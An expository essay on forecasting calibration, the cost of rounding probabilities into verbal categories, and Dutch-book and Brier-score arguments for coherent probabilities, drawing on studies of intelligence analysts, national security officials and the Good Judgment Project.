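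Mandel observed in Policy Options that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. This is the hard–easy effect again, but it can't fully explain the analysts' underconfidence, because they were more underconfident about the harder forecasts than the easier ones. They were also more cautious about matters that were more important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts follow a professional norm of being informative without overstating their case, which would make them most careful when a question is difficult or the stakes are high. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the pair converted 2,013 verbal forecasts into numbers and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. They found no evidence that the analysts had done well mainly because their topics were easy.

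### Officials who were too sure

A much larger study of people in a similar line of work suggests the opposite. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements that 1,894 national security officials made between 2015 and 2023. The officials came from more than forty countries, and most were military officers. They were attending courses at the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College. Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

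Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. When the officials were certain, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups were overconfident, as were men and women, soldiers and civilians, and people answering in either words or numbers. The forecasts were, if anything, worse than the answers about current facts, although Friedman could not make the two sets equally difficult.

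The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. More than two thirds of them did worse than that, and 16% did worse than someone could expect from picking probabilities at random. Still, the statements they thought more likely were true more often, so in Murphy's terms they had some resolution. Their poor reliability worsened their scores by more than this resolution improved them. A 90% answer that is right 58% of the time has an average squared error of 0.58 × 0.1² + 0.42 × 0.9², or about 0.35. With the same knowledge, an answer of 60% would have scored 0.24. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

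The officials' errors were larger at the high end of the scale. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points, whereas the gap at 90% was more than 30. They seemed more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. But Friedman's wording of the questions might have produced this difference, so he ran an experiment. For 280 questions, he randomly gave each official one of two opposite versions, for example whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010 or whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two versions can't both be true, so their average answers should add up to 100% at most. They added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

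Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false, or that they tend to agree with what a question proposes. Either tendency could give the couple a higher figure if they ask "Will he finish by June?" than if they ask "Will he be late?" and subtract the answer from 100%. Friedman recommends considering several possibilities at once. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. He thinks that asking only about a nuclear programme may have made that mistake more likely.

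Before starting the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials received training that took two minutes on average. They saw a chart of how overconfident earlier participants had been and read that nearly everyone would have done better by being less certain. Their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not see the material. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution. The trained officials still did worse than they would have done by answering 50% throughout. Since each official took only one survey, the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted beyond it.

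Friedman says he measured intuitions rather than working assessments. Officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, and they were told not to look anything up. The Canadian forecasts came from finished reports, and the analysts who wrote them had time to research the subject and could largely choose what to predict. These differences may be enough to explain why the officials were overconfident and the Canadian analysts underconfident. They also make general advice risky. Friedman recommends that officials treat something they think likely as closer to 60% than to 90%, but this advice would have made the Canadian forecasts less accurate, because they were already too close to 50%.

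### A forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project fell between these two cases. It recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American agency that funds intelligence research. The forecasters had time to look things up and update their answers as news came in. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of their forecasts, made by 2,860 people about 344 questions over three years. As the forecasters learned more about a question, their confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

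Accounts of the project differ on whether its forecasters were overconfident or underconfident. In a 2015 working paper, Friedman and colleagues called them slightly underconfident. In 2025 Friedman called them moderately overconfident, because things they considered 95% likely happened only about 85% of the time. Moore and colleagues put the forecasters' overconfidence at 3 percentage points.

The two later accounts are compatible. Moore and colleagues found that overconfidence was greatest among the most confident forecasts, so a gap of 10 points near certainty is consistent with an average gap of 3. The 2015 paper used a larger set of the project's forecasts, and when the average error is so small, the choice of forecasts or measure may determine whether it shows up as overconfidence or underconfidence. Moore and colleagues' figure is the best one to use because calibration was their main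 subject. The forecasters were close to well calibrated overall, and a little too sure when they were nearly certain.

The tournament volunteers were much better calibrated than the officials, who were right only 62% of the time when they said 95%. The difference probably has more to do with the conditions of the tournament than with who took part. Friedman also gave the survey from one National War College class to 775 people recruited online, and they were about as overconfident as the officials.

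One of those conditions was training. Some forecasters took about an hour of it, which covered four things:

- looking at how often similar events had happened before
- averaging several opinions, including one's own at different times
- using statistical models and tools such as Bayes' theorem where they fitted
- recognising biases, including both overconfidence and excessive caution

The training halved overconfidence over the following year. Forecasters who had the training and also worked in online teams were overconfident by only 1 point. Unlike Friedman's two-minute warning, the training did more than tell people to be less sure, and the forecasters had a year of scored questions to practise it on.

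### What feedback can teach

The people with the best calibration had usually made many similar judgements and learned the results quickly. Adams and Adams tested the effect of feedback directly in 1958. Their participants judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and saw a record of their calibration after each of five sessions. Thirteen of the fourteen were better calibrated on the last day than on the first, and their average error fell by 48%. The average error rose by 36% among six people who didn't see such a record.

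In 1962 Oskamp compared two kinds of training for judging from a personality test whether a hospital patient had been admitted for psychiatric or medical reasons. One group of psychology students learned rules for making the decision. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, and their confidence stayed at 78%. Another group received feedback on their calibration instead. Their confidence fell from 78% to 74%, and their accuracy stayed at 68%. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in both groups, but only the group that learned rules became more accurate.

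Calibration training doesn't always carry over to new subjects. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, found that most of the learning came after the first round of feedback. The training improved performance modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training. A good record at forecasting rain is therefore weak evidence that someone will be well calibrated on an unrelated subject.

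Feedback matters in theory as well. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that a person whose probabilities obey the rules of probability should always expect to be calibrated if she learns each outcome before making her next forecast. Without that feedback, she should expect it only if she regards the events as independent. Suppose the couple give a 70% chance to each of ten tasks that the builder has promised to finish by April. If they think he is either reliable or hopeless, they should expect him to finish nearly all the tasks on time or almost none, rather than seven. A result far from 70% wouldn't show that their estimate was unreasonable when they made it. But if they hear about each task as it falls due, they can lower their estimates for the rest after the first few delays.

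Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people in calibration may be misplaced. The later tournament results are evidence against treating this conclusion as practical advice, at least for people who forecast similar events repeatedly.

For most people the harder problem is collecting enough forecasts to judge their calibration. If a perfectly calibrated person makes 20 independent claims at 70%, she should expect 14 to be true, but there is more than a one in five chance that fewer than 12 or more than 16 will be. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who said 20% when she should have said 35%, and 80% when she should have said 70%. On a test of 100 questions, her chance of looking perfectly calibrated was as high as 50%. Feedback from a short test can therefore mislead people, and can even lead an overconfident person to give more extreme probabilities. The couple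 could keep a list of their predictions for a year and still learn only whether they were badly wrong.

### Random error that looks like overconfidence

Even a long record can mislead us about why someone's numbers are off. In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that random error in judgements can make people look overconfident even when their underlying beliefs are unbiased.

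Suppose a woman makes 300 predictions. She is 50% confident in 100 of them, 70% confident in another 100 and 90% confident in the rest, and her confidence is perfectly calibrated. But she is a little erratic in putting numbers on it. When she is 90% confident, she says 70% a quarter of the time. When she is 70% confident, she says 90% a quarter of the time and 50% another quarter. When she is 50% confident, she says 70% a quarter of the time.

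Suppose a forecaster's beliefs are well calibrated, but the numbers she states sometimes differ from them. Of 100 times she says "90%", she believes 90% in 75 cases and only 70% in the other 25. About 67.5 of the first group and 17.5 of the second will come true, or 85 in total, so she seems overconfident. Similarly, if she believes 70% in a quarter of the cases where she says "50%", and 50% in the rest, those events will happen 55% of the time. Her errors are as often too low as too high, but the highest numbers she states are more likely to be too high than too low.

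The same predictions can also make her look underconfident. Of the 100 events that really had a 90% chance, she said 90% for 75 and 70% for the other 25. Her average was 85%, which is too low. Calibration studies usually group predictions by the stated probability, which makes random error look like overconfidence. Researchers who group them by how likely the events really were can find underconfidence in the same data.

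Some of the overconfidence in the quiz experiments and in Friedman's survey may therefore be random error, which is likely to be large when people answer dozens of unfamiliar questions in one sitting. But balanced errors wouldn't make the answers to two opposite questions add up to 110%, so the officials' tendency to believe false statements needs another explanation. Random error also can't explain the Canadian analysts' underconfidence, because it makes people look too sure. The analysts may have been even more cautious than they appeared.

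If things the couple call 90% likely happen 60% of the time, their friend should treat their 90% as 60%, whatever the cause. The couple themselves need to know the cause, because the remedy depends on it. If they are consistently too sure, they should move all their numbers towards 50%. If their numbers are erratic, they will do better to make the estimate separately, make it again a week later, and take the average.

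## How much is lost by rounding a probability

If the couple tell their friend that the builder has a 62% chance of finishing on time, he may ask where the 2 came from. He might think "60%" or "likely" would be more honest. This is the false-precision objection: a detailed number suggests more knowledge than the speaker has. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes two versions of it from American intelligence. The scholar Mark Lowenthal asks in a textbook what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", since the analyst is relying on gut feeling anyway. The National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it preferred words because numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

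Lowenthal doubts that the extra detail carries any information. Researchers can test this by rounding a large set of forecasts and checking whether the scores get worse. The Council worries instead about how readers will react, and the couple can partly address that worry by telling their friend that the 62% is a guess.

### The cost to a calibrated forecaster

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability of p but announces some other number m. Her expected Brier score is

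p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)m² = p(1 − p) + (m − p)²

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but announces a rounded value m, rounding adds (m − p)² to her expected squared error, which would be p(1 − p) if she announced p itself. Rounding 62% to 60% adds 0.0004, while rounding it to 50% adds 0.0144, which is 36 times as much.

A word scale sorts probabilities into bins, meaning ranges that it treats as one category. Suppose the forecaster replaces every number in a bin of width w with the bin's midpoint. If her forecasts lie evenly across the bin, their distance from the midpoint runs from −w/2 to w/2, and the average of its square is w²/12. If they lie evenly across the whole scale, her average score before rounding is 1/6, or about 0.167, which gives a yardstick for the loss:

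| Rounding | Average addition to the Brier score | Increase over 0.167 | Largest possible addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the nearest 5 points | 0.0002 | 0.1% | 0.0006 |
| To the nearest 10 points | 0.0008 | 0.5% | 0.0025 |
| Seven equal bins | 0.0017 | 1.0% | 0.0051 |
| Three equal bins | 0.0093 | 5.6% | 0.0278 |
| Two equal bins | 0.0208 | 12.5% | 0.0625 |

The loss grows with the square of the bin width, so doubling the width quadruples the loss. Moving from two bins to seven reduces the loss by 0.019, and moving from seven bins to exact numbers reduces it by only another 0.0017. The couple lose almost nothing by saying 60% instead of 62%, but they lose a good deal by saying only that the builder is more likely than not to finish.

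The logarithmic score gives a different picture near the ends of the scale. The expected cost of announcing m instead of p is

p × ln(p/m) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

When a probability p is rounded to the midpoint m of its bin, the loss for small changes is about (m − p)² ÷ [2m(1 − m)]. Averaged over a bin of width w, this is about w² ÷ [24m(1 − m)]. Bins of the same width lose more near 0 and 1, because m(1 − m) is smaller there. With seven equal bins, the average loss is about 0.003 in the middle bin and roughly four times that in each end bin.

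Moving a probability from 44% to 50% or from 1% to 7% adds 0.0036 to the Brier score. On the logarithmic score, the first change adds about 0.007 and the second about 0.042. The second penalty is larger because the change makes a rare event seem seven times as likely. That change would probably also matter more to someone deciding whether to insure against the event.

### When the detail is worth keeping

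Few people are perfectly calibrated, so the extra digits in a stated probability may be partly or wholly noise. Let b be the number of points the real frequency rises for each one-point rise in the stated probability within a bin. Then b is 1 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster and 0 for someone whose extra digits are pure noise.

If the bin's midpoint m is right on average, events that the forecaster puts at f happen with frequency m + b(f − m), where b is how much the frequency changes per unit change in f. She is off by (1 − b)(f − m) if she keeps f and by b(f − m) if she rounds to m. Keeping f therefore gives the better Brier score exactly when b is greater than 1/2.

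For example, suppose the bin runs from 60% to 80% and the forecaster says 62%. If b is 0.7, events she rates at 62% happen 64.4% of the time, so her number is off by 2.4 points and the bin's midpoint, 70%, by 5.6. If b is only 0.3, they happen 67.6% of the time. Her number is then off by 5.6 points and the midpoint by 2.4, so she should round.

The same criterion follows from work on weather forecasts. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, shows that Murphy's three-part formula is incomplete when a bin contains different forecasts. The missing terms are the variance of the forecasts within each bin, minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. Since b is the covariance divided by the variance, these terms equal the variance times (1 − 2b). If b is above 1/2, this is negative, so the detailed forecasts score better than the binned ones.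 This derivation doesn't need the assumption that the midpoint is right on average. The midpoint only has to equal the average forecast in the bin, because any error in it then worsens the rounded and unrounded scores equally.

Stephenson and colleagues tested the effect of rounding on 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The forecasts combined seven climate models and had a Brier score of 0.19. Sorting them into a few bins, or just one, made the score up to 25% worse.

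Showing that gut feelings are rough is therefore not enough to support Lowenthal's objection. A forecaster's rough numbers are still worth keeping if more than half of the stated difference between them is real. Even when b is 0.3, a reader who knows the forecaster's record can adjust her 62% to 67.6%, which is better than either keeping 62% or rounding to 70%. If she has already rounded to 70%, the reader can't make this adjustment, because she might have meant 62% or 78%.

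Some people fail the test, including the national security officials in Friedman's 2025 survey. Statements they rated at 90% were true only 26 percentage points more often than statements they rated at 10%. If the whole scale is treated as one bin, their b was about a third (26/80).

### Asking the same person again

Asking people for the same probability more than once can also show how much of their answer is noise. *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, by Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, analysed four experiments in which people answered each question three times. Some questions were about the weather on a random day in England, and others were about future events such as an early British general election.

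People's repeated answers varied most in the middle of the scale. The researchers' fitted curves imply a standard deviation of about 17 to 26 points when someone's average answer was 50%, but only 7 to 9 points when it was near 10% or 90%. With so much variation near the middle, the difference between 60% and 62% in a single answer means very little.

Sundh and colleagues think that people recall or imagine a few cases, count those in which the event happens, and then adjust for the small sample. Their estimates of how many cases people use range from about three to seven. Someone who imagines three days in England and finds rain on two of them has little basis for choosing between 62% and 67%.

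Whether this much drift makes the detail worthless depends on how much a person's beliefs vary across questions. If the beliefs are well calibrated, b is roughly the share of the variance in stated numbers that comes from real differences in belief. Suppose the beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions. With 17 points of noise, b is 25² ÷ (25² + 17²), or about 0.68, and the detail is worth keeping. With 26 points of noise, b is about 0.48, and rounding does slightly better. The calculation is rough, partly because the noise is smaller near the ends of the scale, but it suggests that quick, unresearched answers are close to the point where rounding becomes better than keeping the detail.

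Averaging two estimates from the same person halves the variance of the noise if the errors are independent, so the person can't just be remembering their first answer. In the noisier case, b then rises from 0.48 to about 0.65, which is enough to make the detail worth keeping.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

In the largest test of the objection, Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's tournament, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics asked between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin and recalculated the Brier scores.

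The researchers chose the bins to match how intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Seven bins correspond to a scale of probability words, and they tried both equal bins and the unequal ones in the American agencies' current directive. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. Strictly, confidence describes how sound a judgement's basis is, but analysts often seem to use it for probability. In a 2017 assessment, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the election, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The report included a scale of probability words but used none of them in its key judgements. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we assess" and "we judge", which mean only that the analysts think something is more likely true than false.

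The table gives the average percentage by which each kind of rounding worsened the scores. Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers in each year of the tournament.

| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Directive's seven words | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
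| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

Rounding made every group's forecasts less accurate on every scale. With seven equal bins, the average loss of 1.9% could be due to chance, but the median loss of 1.2% was statistically significant. Better forecasters lost more accuracy, so a rule that makes everybody use the same few words does the most harm to the most useful forecasts.

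The losses for two and three bins are more than twice what the formula gives for evenly spread forecasts, and the superforecasters' losses are many times larger. One reason is that the forecasts clustered near the ends of the scale, with 19% at exactly 0% or 100%. Rounding moves a 1% forecast by 24 percentage points when the only choices are 25% and 75%. Its expected score is also close to zero before rounding, so even a modest increase is proportionally large.

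The estimated loss also depends on the method of averaging. Friedman and colleagues calculated the percentage loss for each question and then averaged the percentages. If rounding raises the score on an easy question from 0.01 to 0.03 and on a hard one from 0.30 to 0.31, the losses are 200% and about 3%. Their average is 102%, although the total score has risen by only 10%.

This makes the 562% easy to misread. If the superforecasters were calibrated, rounding to two bins could add at most 0.0625 to their expected score, about two thirds of their original 0.093. Rounding to seven equal bins could add at most 0.0051, or 5.5%, compared with the 40.4% in the table. The superforecasters' median losses, which a few easy questions affect less, were 142% with two bins and 10% with seven. Two or three categories are clearly too few for good forecasters, but the case against a well-designed scale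 of seven is much weaker.

The loss also depends on the design of the scale. For evenly spread forecasts, the loss from rounding to the directive's words would be about 0.0033, nearly twice as much as with seven equal bins, because "likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25 percentage points. The words did better than equal bins in the tournament because many of the forecasts fell in the categories at the ends, which are only 5 points wide.

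### Where rounding helped

One result supports the sceptics. Friedman and colleagues looked at each of the seven equal bins separately and found that rounding ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates, those below about 14% or above about 86%, improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median logarithmic score by 7.5%. However, the average Brier score in these bins worsened by 3.4%.

The likely explanation is overconfidence, which was greatest among the tournament's most confident forecasts. Rounding a forecast from 1% to 7% makes it less detailed but also more cautious, and an overconfident forecaster may gain more from the caution than she loses in detail. She would gain even more by moving all her extreme forecasts towards 50% while keeping them distinct. Superforecasters did not share this overconfidence, and rounding their extreme estimates worsened the median Brier score by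 32%, compared with 1% for their estimates near 50%.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each forecaster could use, by finding the smallest number of equal bins at which the median loss from rounding was no longer statistically significant. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins. The regression estimate was about three for an otherwise average forecaster who had no training and worked alone. The hour of training added about two thirds of a bin, and working in a team added a little over a third.

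The three-bin result supports Lowenthal less than it seems to, because it is closer to a minimum. The test can't detect small losses without a great many forecasts, and a calibrated forecaster loses only 0.0017 with seven bins. People who answered more questions had higher bin counts, and the researchers acknowledge that this may be partly because the test had more data. Grouping the results by question instead of by person gives an average of 6.1 bins, with more than seven on 42% of the questions.

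Numeracy, education and thinking style did not predict how many bins a person could use once the researchers took forecasting skill into account, so Kent's "poets" can't refuse to give numbers on the ground that only mathematicians can use them well.

### What the tournament leaves untested

All the tournament's forecasters gave numbers, and the researchers rounded them afterwards, so the study measures how much information is lost when a number is rounded to a category. Nobody was randomly assigned to answer in words, so the study can't show whether people think better or worse when they know they will have to give a number.

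The method also assumes that readers take each word to mean the middle of its official range. Since many readers take "very likely" to mean 70% or less, the real loss from using words is probably larger than the table shows. This extra loss comes from misunderstanding rather than rounding, and an organisation could avoid it by publishing rounded numbers.

People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. To check that the result didn't depend on easy last-minute forecasts, the researchers separated out those made in the final two weeks that were within 5 points of 0% or 100%. The result held for the remaining forecasts, both short-range and long-range by the tournament's standards. But these findings don't show whether a forecaster can distinguish 60% from 65% for an event ten years away.

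The forecasters were also volunteers who had each made at least 25 predictions in a year, and 57% had completed postgraduate training. Their questions all had clear answers that the organisers could check later. The low b of the officials in Friedman's survey suggests that the tournament result would not hold for people who answer quickly and without research.

### How people round when left alone

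Most people round without being told to. Forecasters in the tournament were free to give more exact probabilities, but 49% of their forecasts were multiples of ten percentage points and another 25% were multiples of five. In the middle of the scale, this habit is harmless because rounding to the nearest five points reduces a calibrated forecaster's accuracy very little. It matters more near the ends, where rounding a 2% chance to 0% treats a possible event as impossible.

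Older Americans round even more. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) examines answers from a national survey that asks people every two years about the chance of events such as living to 75 or leaving an inheritance. Only 1.4% of the answers about living to 75 were not multiples of five. The highest share for any question was 7%, for the one about medical bills above $8,000.

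About half of the respondents gave more exact answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. This is sensible because the difference between 1% and 4% usually matters more than the difference between 51% and 54%. Rounding habits were also fairly stable, with about 80% of respondents staying in the same category or moving to a neighbouring one from one survey to the next.

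Giustinelli and colleagues use this stability to work out what a particular person means by a number. If somebody's answers include 5%, 30%, 60% and 85%, they infer that she rounds to the nearest five near the ends and the nearest ten in the middle, so her 60% could mean anything from 55% to 65%. If somebody else only says 0%, 50% or 100%, his 50% could mean anything from 25% to 75%. Manski and Molinari proposed an earlier version of this method in 2010, and suggested that people may round to keep things simple or to convey that they only partly know. The couple's friend could do something similar by noticing whether they ever say anything other than 50% or 90%.

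### "Fifty-fifty"

An answer of 50% is especially hard to interpret, because some people use it to mean they have no idea. In the survey of older Americans, 34% of answers about whether the stock market would rise over the next year were 50%, compared with 5% of answers about leaving any inheritance. Many of the stock market answers may have been sincere, but surveys have also found suspiciously many 50% answers about events that are plainly unlikely, such as dying of breast cancer.

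Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess of 50% answers to the form of the question. The excess appeared when people could write any number and disappeared when they chose from a scale with the options printed on it. Without the scale, some people apparently wrote 50% to mean "fifty–fifty", in the sense of not knowing.

This adds much more error than ordinary rounding. If a person who would have chosen 5% from a printed scale writes 50% instead, and 5% is right, her expected Brier score rises by 0.45², or about 0.20. That is more than a hundred times the average increase from rounding to seven equal bins. A researcher who takes her answer literally will also conclude that she is very afraid of a disease she has hardly thought about.

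Using words instead of numbers doesn't remove the problem. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared probabilities expressed in words, in numbers and in both, in an experiment with 1,202 people. The excess of fifty-fifty readings was smaller when people received a number, with or without a word, than when they received a word alone. If the couple have no idea whether the builder will finish on time, they should tell their friend so instead of saying 50%.

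### When rounding changes a decision

A small loss in score matters for some decisions and not for others. Suppose the friend wants to hire a van for 1 July to help the couple move back. A refundable booking costs £10 extra, but with an ordinary booking he will lose a £40 deposit if the builder is late. The refundable booking is worth the extra £10 if the chance that the builder is late is above 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

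If the couple put that chance at 22%, the friend's expected loss from an ordinary booking is £8.80, so he should not pay the extra £10. If they put it at 42%, his expected loss is £16.80, so he should. On the American intelligence scale, both chances are "unlikely", a word that covers 20% to 45%. If the friend knows the scale and takes the midpoint of 32.5%, he will expect to lose £13, so he will pay for the refundable booking in both cases. That is the right choice at 42%, but at 22% it costs him £1.20 on average.

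Rounding leads to a wrong choice only when the break-even point lies between the original number and the rounded one. The expected cost is then the sum at stake multiplied by the difference between the original number and the break-even point. If the refundable booking cost £12.80 extra, the break-even point would be 32%, and the same rounding would cost the friend an expected £4. If it cost £20 extra, the break-even point would be 50%, and he would correctly refuse it whether he heard "22%" or "unlikely".

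Averaged over every break-even point from 0% to 100%, the expected cost of rounding is the sum at stake multiplied by half of what rounding adds to the Brier score, or (m − p)²/2. For the friend's £40 and a move from 22% to 32.5%, that is about 22p. The increase in the Brier score therefore measures how much rounding would cost people on average if nobody knew what decisions they faced.

The couple know their friend is deciding whether to book the van, so they need to tell him only whether the chance of lateness is above or below 25%. A weather service or an intelligence agency has many readers with different break-even points, so no single set of bins will suit them all.

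## What consistency among probabilities guarantees

Suppose the couple tell their friend that the builder has a 60% chance of finishing by the end of June, and on the same day tell their landlord that he has a 55% chance of being late. They can tell something is wrong before July, because the two chances should add up to 100% but add up to 115%. Philosophers call a set of stated probabilities coherent if it obeys the rules of probability and incoherent otherwise. They have two main arguments that incoherence is a real fault, one about bets and the other about Brier scores.

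### Bets that lose whatever happens

Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, remarked in passing that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the rules, so that the person would lose in any event. A book here is a set of bets. Philosophers now call one that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, though they disagree about where the name came from. De Finetti developed the idea in 1937, and the usual argument now runs roughly as follows:

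1. A person's probabilities are betting rates, at which the person thinks it equally fair to buy or to sell a bet.
2. The person will take any combination of bets at those rates.
3. If the rates break the rules of probability, some combination of bets loses money whatever happens.
4. It is irrational to be open to such a loss, so it is irrational to have probabilities that break the rules.

A bookmaker can sell the couple a ticket for £60 that pays £100 if the builder is on time, and another for £55 that pays £100 if he is late. They spend £115 and collect £100, so they lose £15 either way. If they had said 60% and 30%, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from them for £90 and collect £100.

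The third premise is a mathematical theorem, and similar bets prove it for each of the axioms. But as Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments*, the theorem alone gives no reason to obey the rules of probability, because people who obey them might be open to sure losses too. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that if a person's rates obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those rates can guarantee a loss.

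### Objections to the betting argument

The other premises are easier to attack. People's betting prices can differ from their beliefs for reasons that have nothing to do with probability. Hájek's example is someone who needs a dollar for the bus home and will gamble at bad odds to get it. The bets could pay out in utility, a measure of how much the person values each outcome, instead of money. But the standard way to define utility uses a theorem, also by Ramsey, that already yields probabilities obeying the rules, so the Dutch book would add little.

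People may also reasonably refuse to take two bets together even if they would accept either one alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a person with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus home. He might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, because he could lose his bus fare.

The couple could also refuse to bet, or never meet a bookmaker. Hájek argues that the bare possibility of a Dutch book is a weak reason to be coherent, just as the possibility of dying painfully in Venice is hardly a reason never to go there. A foolish bookmaker could also buy both of the couple's tickets for £115 and collect only £100, giving them a sure £15 gain. Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and it seems to give people an equally good reason to be incoherent. He answers by assuming that people also accept bets that look better than fair. Coherent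 people can then make sure gains too, for instance if somebody offers them both tickets for £95, but only incoherent people accept sure losses.

A subtler objection is that the first premise assumes part of what the argument is meant to prove. £60 is a fair price for the first ticket only if the couple give lateness a 40% chance, but they give it 55%. By their own numbers, buying the ticket has an expected value of 0.6 × £40 − 0.55 × £60 = −£9, so they should refuse it. They would be indifferent to buying the first ticket at £60 ÷ 1.15, or £52.17, and the other at £55 ÷ 1.15, or £47.83. These prices add up to £100, so the bookmaker can't profit by selling them both tickets at those prices. Wroński and Godziszewski argue in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist* that a whole class of people with incoherent beliefs is immune to the classical Dutch book.

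Finally, it isn't always irrational to accept a bet that is sure to lose. A person who has never heard that mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem may reasonably be less than certain of it, and so may bet against it at good enough odds, even though that bet is sure to lose.

The most common reply to these objections is that the monetary loss only illustrates a conflict in how a person values things, a view several philosophers trace to Ramsey. The couple's two tickets are together worth exactly £100, but the couple value them at £115 because the tickets came separately. Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, wants to locate the fault in the beliefs themselves. He points out elsewhere that if a Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone who broke the rules, breaking them would be unwise, but the torture wouldn't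 make the beliefs defective as beliefs. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, compares incoherence to logical inconsistency. She counts people as incoherent if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved.

These replies still assume that people's beliefs guide how they value bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, given idealized assumptions about this link, the argument shows a defect in how people with incoherent probabilities evaluate their options. That is enough for the couple, who want to use their probabilities to decide about the flat, but it is less compelling for someone who states a probability out of curiosity and will never act on it.

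### Changing a probability later

David Lewis extended the argument to how people revise their probabilities. By the couple's earlier figures, there was a 36% chance that the electrician would not have started by 1 May. If that happens, their probability of an on-time finish should fall from 60% to about 33%. Suppose they plan to lower it only to 50%.

The bookmaker can pay them £33.33 today for a ticket that pays £100 if the builder is on time, and the deal is cancelled if the electrician starts by 1 May. He also sells them a £3.60 ticket that pays £10 if the electrician hasn't started by then. If the electrician hasn't started by 1 May, they will think £50 a fair price to buy back the first ticket. They lose £16.67 on that ticket and gain £6.40 on the other, so they end up £10.27 worse off. If the electrician has started, the first deal is cancelled and they lose the £3.60 they paid for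 the second ticket.

Philosophers accept this version less widely. Christensen objects that a husband and wife can have conflicting beliefs without either being irrational, even though a bookmaker could exploit them jointly. If one gives the builder 60% and the other gives him 85%, the bookmaker can buy a ticket from the first for £60 and sell it to the second for £85. The household loses £25, but this shows only that the couple disagree. Christensen thinks the same may be true of one person at two times.

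### Scores that could have been better in every case

The other argument, which doesn't involve money, compares incoherent probabilities with coherent ones by their Brier scores. It is easiest to see in the conjunction fallacy, a mistake named by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a 1983 paper, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a concern for social justice. Most people thought it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, but the mistake is tempting even when the wording is clear, because an added detail can make a story more believable.

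The couple might make the same mistake. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that the builder will hire a second plasterer, and a 50% chance that he will both hire one and finish by the end of June. The combination sounds more plausible because the extra help explains the punctual finish. A bookmaker could sell them a £50 ticket on the combination and buy a £40 ticket from them on the hiring alone. The table shows what they would lose and the sum of their two Brier scores, before and after they change both probabilities to 45%.

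| What happens | Loss on the bets | Score with 40% and 50% | Score with 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| He hires and finishes on time | £10 | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| He hires and finishes late | £110 | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| He doesn't hire | £10 | 0.410 | 0.405 |

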